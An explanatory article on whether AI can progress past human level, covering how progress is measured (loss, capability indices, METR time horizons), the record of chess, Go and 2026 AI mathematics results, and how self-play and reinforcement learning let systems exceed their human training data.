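# Whether AI progress can continue past human level, and what drives it

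## What "past human level" means and how progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have matched and then overtaken people at one task after another, beginning with games such as chess and reaching parts of research mathematics by 2026. It is an open question whether they will keep improving once they match human performance more broadly, and what would drive further progress. One view is that AI will level off near human ability because current systems learn so much from text that people wrote. Another is that human ability is just a point on a longer scale, and AI will continue past it as long as developers can supply more computing power, better methods and more experience to learn from.

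### How developers make and run a model

Most of the systems in question are large language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in text and produces text. Developers build one in two main stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network goes through a very large body of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The network learns the rules of grammar and the facts of chemistry because they help it predict the next token, without anyone writing them in.

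In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing a proof or a program. A scorer grades each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program's tests. Heavy use of reinforcement learning produced the "reasoning models" that developers began to release in 2024, which write out long stretches of working before they answer.

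Inference means running the finished model. The weights normally stay fixed, but results depend on how much computation the model uses. A model that can do ten times as much reasoning, or attempt the same problem many times, often solves problems it would otherwise get wrong. Many models now also run as agents, in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A score therefore reflects the model's tools and the amount of computation it was allowed, as well as the model itself.

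### Human level and superintelligence

"Human level" means little without a specified comparison group (the median person, a typical expert, or the best expert) and set of tasks. For example, many adults have never learned chess, so a program could beat the median person at it and still lose to every member of a chess club.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a general system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, if tens of thousands of experts worked on a single problem for ten years, a superintelligence would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. A system that is superhuman in only one field, such as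 the Go program AlphaGo, does not qualify as superintelligence.

The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010 so that the human level stays fixed. People with better tools can do more, and in the extreme case they could match any superintelligence by first building one and then asking it for the answer.

The two marks are far apart, and a system at expert level across a broad range of work, but no higher, would fall somewhere between them. Genewein and colleagues concede that such a system could also be called a kind of superintelligence. "Past human level" can therefore mean passing the median person, the typical expert, the best expert or a whole research field, and evidence that a system has passed one of these levels is not evidence that it has passed the next.

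Researchers call AI's abilities "jagged" because a system does not pass any of these marks on all tasks at once. By 2026 AI had proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, a result that very few mathematicians could reach. Yet in November 2026 METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, reported much weaker results on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap is closing, though, as METR rated the newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a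 year earlier.

This unevenness comes partly from training, since reinforcement learning needs a score and nobody has a quick, automatic way to score research ideas. It also arises because evolution made people very good at seeing and moving but rather poor at long calculations, so a machine with a different history will look uneven next to them. There may therefore never be a system at exactly human level. Current models already exceed people at many tasks, so by the time one matches the median person on the remaining tasks, it will be far above that person on the others.

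Some researchers conclude that a single general scale is misleading. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence is not general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. He is good at chess by human standards, but cheap programs play far better, so in their view humans as a species are bad at the game and cannot see it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that time, memory and attention are always limited, and that under real constraints people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

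Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, formalized the single scale by defining intelligence as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler tasks. Genewein and colleagues use this definition as a way of thinking and do not try to compute it. Any practical average has to use a selection of tasks, and that selection can make the same system look ahead of people or behind them. This is a good reason to distrust a single score, but not to expect a ceiling near human ability. The Carlsen example suggests that the scale extends well past the best human.

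### Three measures of progress

**Pretraining loss** is how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th token the probability pᵢ before seeing it, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A lower loss is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss L of ln 4, or about 1.39, the same as if it were choosing evenly among four options. The perplexity is this number of options, e to the power L, so researchers also report the loss as log-perplexity. Cutting the loss to 1.10 would reduce the perplexity from four to about three.

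Loss is precise, easy to compute and needs no human graders. It also tends to fall predictably as developers add computation. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to a model's size, data and computing power, and it often appears as a nearly straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. This means that each further cut in the loss requires multiplying the computation. Cuts of the same size don't always bring the same gain in ability, because the loss is an average over all tokens and can fall when the model gets better at guessing punctuation or when it begins to follow proofs. Some text is also inherently unpredictable, such as the name a novelist will pick, so the curve has to flatten eventually even if ability keeps rising. Loss figures are directly comparable only on the same text split into the same tokens, and they leave out whatever reinforcement learning adds later.

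**A capability index** combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, and the AI company Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. The method comes from school testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets it out for a mathematics index of the same type: the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

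P = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the results at once. Models that never took the same test can still share a scale, as long as other models link their tests, and the index can go on rising after the older benchmarks top out.

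The units of that scale come from the S-curve. With aⱼ set to 1, going from 50% to 73% on a question counts as one unit of ability, and so does going from 73% to 88%. The data don't show that these are equal gains in anything a user would care about, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the chart and squeeze others. The scale also depends on the choice of tests. Benchmark designers choose tasks that separate the current models, and lately many of those tasks have been in mathematics and programming.

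Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, with a trend two to three times as steep for those models. Those three measures rely heavily on mathematics and code. The fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change of pace. That null result is weak because Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data. Still, the speed-up may be partly specific to verifiable tasks.

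**The time horizon** is METR's measure, and it puts ability into units of human working time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives the reason for choosing length: agents seemed to struggle with stringing many actions together more than with any single step. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve to the model's chance of success p on a task that takes people t minutes:

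log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p, the model's probability of success, is one half. This length equals 2^(α/β). GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task. Models are compared with professionals who have about five years' experience on average but no prior familiarity with each task. METR likens them to new hires or freelancers. Somebody who already knows the project would often need less time, so a model can match METR's contractors and still do worse than the person who does that job every day.

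On a logarithmic chart, the horizons have risen in roughly a straight line, which means they have doubled at roughly regular intervals. This is steady progress in ability only if every doubling adds the same amount of ability. Treating ability as proportional to hours instead gives an absurd result. According to Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. If ability were proportional to hours, that one release would have added more ability than the whole earlier history of AI.

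Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line term in log₂ t with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range, tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks could add new flat or steep stretches to the curve.

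Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend in time horizons less than the horizons themselves. In a LessWrong reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

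Changing the tasks shifts horizons far more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR has said it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, so I don't think this refutes METR. But it does show that a horizon on tidy software tasks can't be treated as a horizon on jobs.

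All tests of this kind eventually saturate. Once models solve nearly every task, the test can no longer distinguish between strong models and stronger ones. Opus 4.6 came so close to the limit of METR's tasks that the 95% confidence interval on its twelve-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was labelling every measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks.

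Human baselines also become harder to collect as tasks get longer and more difficult. Even in the older set of tasks, METR had no valid human timing for 29% and used an expert's figure instead. Timing people on a task that takes months is slow and expensive, and timing them on a task that no human can do is impossible. Hours of human work therefore stop being a usable measure above the level of the best expert, though testers can still rank AI systems against each other or set problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

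### Three questions about further progress

Whether AI can go well past human level depends on three separate questions: whether anything caps ability near the human level, whether the inputs to AI development can keep growing, and how much ability each further unit of input adds. Even if nothing caps ability there, progress could still stall near human level because chips or money ran short. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems working together, and expect diminishing returns or hard limits on the inputs to determine how far AI gets.

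Researchers often roll the main inputs into one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

Effective compute is physical computation times algorithmic efficiency, and physical computation is spending times computation per dollar. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed performance, so a method that reaches the same score with a third of the computation is three times as efficient. If a company doubles its budget, buys chips that do twice as much computation per dollar and adopts that method, its effective compute rises 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 times. The formula is a simplification, since a method may save a smaller or larger share of the computation for a large model than for a small one.

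How much a twelvefold rise adds to ability depends on the returns to effective compute. If every equal step in ability takes ten times the effective compute of the step before, exponential growth in effective compute yields only linear progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues regard anything between these as possible. The answer also depends on the measure, because the same series of models shows linear growth in doublings of the time horizon and exponential growth in hours.

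## Why human ability need not be a ceiling: the record in chess, Go and mathematics

The usual argument for expecting AI to pass human level is that human ability depends largely on how human bodies and lives work, and computers have neither. We can check this argument against chess, Go and mathematics, where machines have passed expert level and there is a record of what happened afterwards.

### The limits on a human brain

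An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy of a resting body, and for most of human history a brain that used more energy meant finding more food. A person has perhaps twenty years of childhood and education to learn the basics of a field, and the next person has to start from nothing. Natural selection also did little to favour skill at number theory. It favoured people who survived and raised children, and it worked through small changes to the brains of earlier animals.

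Computers don't have these limits. A data centre can fill several buildings, and one that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. A large language model goes through more text in pretraining than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. Genewein and colleagues list further differences, including that an AI's working memory can be far larger than a person's and that it can take in several books within seconds. Chips also switch faster than neurons fire, and developers can copy a trained model exactly. These advantages grow as computers get more powerful.

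The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to build a technological civilization, because they were the first animals able to build one and did so as soon as they had evolved enough intelligence. He saw no reason to think they are close to the maximum possible.

The argument has gaps. Brains have limits that computers lack, but that doesn't mean anyone knows how to use the extra capacity. Even five million brains' worth of electricity won't help without a good training method. Some human limits may also be useful. Genewein and colleagues cite the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that people can process far more than they can say or hear, and that this forces them to form compact models of the world and of each other. A machine that exchanges huge amounts of raw data may not need such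 abstractions and so may never form them. Training on human text seems to give models many human abstractions anyway, though it's unclear whether that is enough.

Some tasks also have their own ceiling. Any attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can be better at it. In draughts, perfect play is above the human level, but machines have reached it. Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and their program cannot lose. How far AI can surpass people in a field therefore depends partly on how much better than the best human it is possible to be.

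### Chess since 1997

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov was rated about 2,800, and scoring 3½ out of 6 against him corresponds to a rating of roughly 2,860, though six games are too few for an accurate figure. Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine that could examine about 200 million positions a second. Its engineers hand-wrote the rules for judging those positions, with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

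Programs on ordinary hardware soon did better. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a PC, beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. Three years later Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone and examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points from ten games.

The best chess engines have gained something like 750 rating points since they passed the human champion, while the highest human rating has barely moved. CCRL, a volunteer project that plays chess engines against each other, rated the best engine at roughly 3,200 in 2008 and rates recent versions of Stockfish a little above 3,600. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014, which is 31 points above Kasparov's best in 1999.

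These figures are rough, because engine ratings now come almost entirely from games against other engines, and the scale may have drifted from the human one. At face value, a gap of more than 700 points means that Carlsen would score one or two points in a hundred games. Handicap matches suggest that the gap is indeed large. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, started each of four games against the engine Komodo with an advantage, such as an extra pawn, and still lost the match 2½–1½.

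Chess programs improved through the human range with no sign of a barrier. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, covers the Swedish computer chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, a period that includes the years when programs overtook the human champions. The group found mostly regular gains, with one jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress.

Chess engines' gains seem to be shrinking. The best engines gained around 350 Elo points in the eleven years after Deep Blue's match and around 400 in the eighteen years since. Part of the reason is that chess is probably a draw with perfect play, which would make Elo ratings flatten as engines approach perfection. Suppose an engine draws 90% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. The perfect player scores 55%, which is a lead of only 35 points. If the engine draws 98%, the lead is 7 points. Top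 engines already draw nearly every game they begin from the normal starting position, so organizers of engine championships make them start from unbalanced openings to get some wins. In chess, diminishing returns near a real ceiling set in hundreds of points above the best human.

### Go: AlphaGo and its successors

Go held out for longer. A player has around 250 legal moves at a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody managed to write good rules for judging a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions instead, first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, put four versions on one Elo scale:

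| Version | Best-known result | Date | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 | October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 | May 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | Published October 2017 | 5,185 |

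Lee Sedol had a rating of about 3,500 in a public ranking of professionals when he played AlphaGo. AlphaGo therefore went from well below the best humans to more than a thousand points above them in about two years. Ratings from games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so AlphaGo's later ratings may be too high. But the Master version also won all 60 of its online games against top professionals before it played Ke Jie.

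Each successive version of AlphaGo relied less on people. AlphaGo Lee had started from human games, while AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules, started from random play and learned entirely by playing against itself (self-play). Human professionals have since learned from Go programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than five million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that play improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared, evidence that centuries of human study had left many good moves undiscovered.

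Later Go programs had a weakness that much weaker players could exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo, a free Go program stronger than any professional. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. Its main trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

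*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against this weakness, including training on the attack itself and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the same attack.

KataGo therefore plays far better than the best professionals in ordinary games but worse than a decent amateur in one kind of position. The attacks suggest that a system can surpass the best expert on average and still have blind spots that no expert has, which matters a great deal wherever an opponent can search for them. The attacks don't suggest a ceiling near human ability, because the positions KataGo misjudges are easy for people to judge.

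### Mathematics in 2026

The record in mathematics consists of what AI could and couldn't prove at a given date, since the field has no Elo rating. In June 2026 the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). In August an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude, which the company had asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, produced a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis itself as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

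OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by 21 September the model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing questions.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they fall into 372 groups, out of about 4,000 problems the model had tried. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. So the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried and made some progress on 9%, where the problems were open ones that specialists had failed to solve.

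The results cover most areas of mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the papers on computer science and neighbouring fields, includes a proof that five colours are too few to colour the plane if points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. It also includes a way to multiply two n × n matrices in roughly n^2.25 steps, where the best earlier exponent was about 2.37. Most of the 372 results are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many cases.

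Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that around 45% of the papers have some Lean code, while Leech and colleagues count 42% with a complete certificate. Readers still have to check what the code proves. For example, a careless Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem might omit the requirement that the numbers be positive, and then 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Xena found that in about 38 of 290 cases, OpenAI's code does not state the paper's main theorem. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, instead proves an impressive corollary, which is all OpenAI had promised.

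OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs and note that such repairs are normal in research mathematics.

People chose the 4,000 problems and trained the model, but they seem to have done little of the mathematics. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't see how much guidance the others contained. The work also didn't need an enormous amount of computation. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000.

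Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and hundreds of papers explore what would follow if it were true.

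Computers could check the code within a day, though it was too long for any person to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland reported matching checks on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Five days after the release, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter.

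Alpöge contributed much more here than the people behind most of OpenAI's results. He came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and he steered the search to the right analogous case. Claude then did much of the rest and outpaced him near the end, in areas where he was not an expert. The proof also relies on many published results by earlier mathematicians. It is therefore stronger evidence of what a strong mathematician and an AI can do together than of what Claude could have done alone.

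Chess also had a period when human partners made computers stronger. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Engines have since improved so much that a human partner adds little. The same may happen in mathematics, though one proof is not enough evidence to tell.

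Hardly anyone expected the result so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year.

It's less clear that the problem was beyond human reach. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems, but it may yet work (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

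AI has passed the typical research mathematician at finding proofs of stated problems and, at least in breadth and speed, the best ones. A mathematician's job also includes choosing questions and explaining the answers. Alpöge released no readable paper, and people are still trying to understand the argument. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide within two days with the help of several AI systems, but the guide reduces the proof to thirteen statements that it does not prove.

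### Objections

Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of practice games and learn from the result of each one. Running a company is very different, and superhuman play at Go may be only weak evidence that AI can surpass people at work of that kind. Poker is somewhat closer to such work because it involves hidden cards and bluffing, and programs beat leading professionals at it in 2017 and 2019. Mathematics is closer still, because mathematicians have no list of legal moves from which to choose their next idea. But a finished Lean proof is as easy to score as a game of chess. All of the best evidence for progress past expert level comes from verifiable tasks, and METR's finding that models did much worse at designing new tests of AI fits this pattern.

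Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, which would leave AI able to solve the hardest problems but bad at planning a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Both views allow for very strong AI where there is a test, and they differ mostly on how much important work has one. A chip design or a new drug, for example, can eventually pass or fail, but each trial may cost millions and take years. It is hard to say what would count as a test of a good foreign policy.

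Passing people in one field has also been a poor guide to when AI would pass them in the next. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nineteen years after Deep Blue's win, and it took another decade for AI to settle famous open problems in mathematics. Chess and Go are not a random sample of fields, since people write about them because machines won. Newer systems are broader, however. Deep Blue could play only chess. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but needed separate training for each. The model behind OpenAI's manuscripts worked across most of mathematics. This breadth makes it more likely that a gain in one field will carry over to others, but doesn't guarantee it for any particular field.

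A more basic objection is that "past human level" makes little sense. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and that people wrongly picture it as a ladder, with humans on one rung and AI climbing past. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which is more than most people could manage, and a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. Kelly expects many kinds of machine mind, each strong in some ways and weak in others, because engineering trade-offs prevent any design from being the best at everything. He also asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already near the limit.

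Much of this is right, and it fits the uneven record of current systems. But the case for AI passing people doesn't depend on intelligence being a single scale. If intelligence consists of a hundred separate abilities, a system can pass the best human on ninety of them, and which jobs people keep will depend on the other ten. Trade-offs constrain a single design more than a collection of designs, and one computer can run both a chess engine and a language model. In chess and Go, people turned out to be nowhere near the limit, even after centuries of study by very able players. Kelly's question about the limit remains open for abilities that nobody knows how to measure, such as political judgment, where it would be hard to tell whether a machine had passed the best human.

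## How a system learns more than its human examples contain

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what people wrote. If it did this perfectly, its writing about physics would contain the same mistakes as human physics texts, in the same proportions. A model trained by imitation alone therefore seems able to equal people but not surpass them. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem by using no human games. Developers of general-purpose systems can't start from nothing, because random typing almost never produces a correct proof or a working program. They start with human text and then add training that gets its information from other sources.

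### What imitation alone can do

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a pure imitator can beat the people it learned from. Suppose k experts answer question x, and expert i gives answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). A model that perfectly imitates a dataset drawn equally from all of them ends up with their average:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × (f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)).

If the model answers by drawing at random from these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. So the worry is correct for a model that answers this way.

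But developers can also change how the model picks its answer. They set a "temperature" τ, which in the usual form raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. As τ approaches zero, the model nearly always gives its single most probable answer. For example, five players might each find the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise make a blunder, a different one for each player. Averaged over the five, the best move has a probability of 40% and each blunder has 12%. A model that imitates all five at low temperature will nearly always play the best move, as if the players had voted, even though each player usually blunders.

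Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from the chess website Lichess. They trained small language models on the moves as text, without showing them a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating, then played 300 games against the engine Stockfish at three reduced strengths. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The gain came mainly from a small share of positions, presumably those where a weak player is likely to blunder.

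The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player plays roughly like a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that random errors don't explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000. The stronger players' moves were also less varied, so a vote among them could correct less.

Averaging therefore removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but not those that nearly everyone makes. Repeating the process would also soon stop helping, because a low-temperature model plays much the same way every time, and a second model trained on its games would have few scattered errors left to remove. Zhang and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of a model finding solutions beyond a human expert.

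Imitation can also combine people's knowledge. A model trained on the writing of a medical expert and a legal expert can do better across the two fields than either of them. Language models already cover more subjects than any person does.

Predicting text can even require more skill than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the page only had to multiply, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes correctly. So the writers' skill does not set an upper limit on the skill a model can learn from next-token prediction. However, next-token prediction is a poor way to train a model far beyond the writers' level, because few tokens in ordinary text demand such skill and each provides only a weak training signal.

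### The loop behind AlphaZero

AlphaZero shows how a system can improve without better examples to copy. Its neural network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability p(a) for each legal move a, and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The weights are random at first, so both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The program searches ahead from the current position, trying 800 continuations. It favours moves with a high p and moves that have led to positions with a high v, and it occasionally tries moves it has neglected.
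2. It counts how often it tried each move and turns the counts into new probabilities π(a). These are usually better than p(a), because they reflect what happens several moves later.
3. It picks a move using π, carries on against itself until the game ends, and records the result z.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a), plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The squared term improves the network's judgment of positions. The sum makes the network propose at once the moves that the search took 800 tries to find.

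For example, the network might give a capture a probability of 50% and a quiet pawn move 5%. The search tries the capture, finds that this usually loses the queen three moves later, and turns to other moves. If 600 of the 800 continuations end up starting with the pawn move, π for that move is 75%, and training pushes the network's 5% towards 75%. The next search starts from better guesses, so it tries more promising lines in its 800 continuations and finds moves the previous search would have missed.

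Searching ahead makes a network play much better. In DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo Zero, which used much the same loop, the network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice without looking ahead, and 5,185 when it searched. Training a network to produce the results of its own slower search directly is a form of distillation.

The new information in this loop comes from the rules of the game. They determine exactly what each move leads to and who has won, and the program can apply them millions of times with little computation. Self-play also gives the program an equally strong opponent at every stage, and since somebody usually wins, the program can learn from even the first random games.

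### The language-model version

Language models learn from a similar loop of sampling, checking and reinforcing. In the usual setup, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program called a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*).

In a common method called GRPO, training pushes the probability of each answer up or down according to

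A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that problem. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, with a limit that discourages large changes in a single update.

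If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and they must keep finding harder ones as it improves. AlphaZero had an evenly matched opponent to learn from, but a language model has no equivalent when a problem is far beyond its ability.

The checker usually tests only the end result, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number earns the full reward, and a nearly perfect proof with one error earns nothing.

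Reasoning at inference does roughly for a language model what search does for AlphaZero. The model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but everything it has written becomes input for the next one. By writing out its working, it can store intermediate results, test a guess and go back if the guess fails. Reinforcement learning strengthens these habits because they lead to correct answers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with reinforcement learning in 2025, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nobody had shown it long solutions. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

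In charts for early reasoning models, a hundredfold increase in computation at inference often appears to lift a benchmark score from about 20% to about 80%. Achieving the same rise through more reinforcement learning seems to take about a ten-thousandfold increase in computation. Both estimates apply only where the score doesn't level off first.

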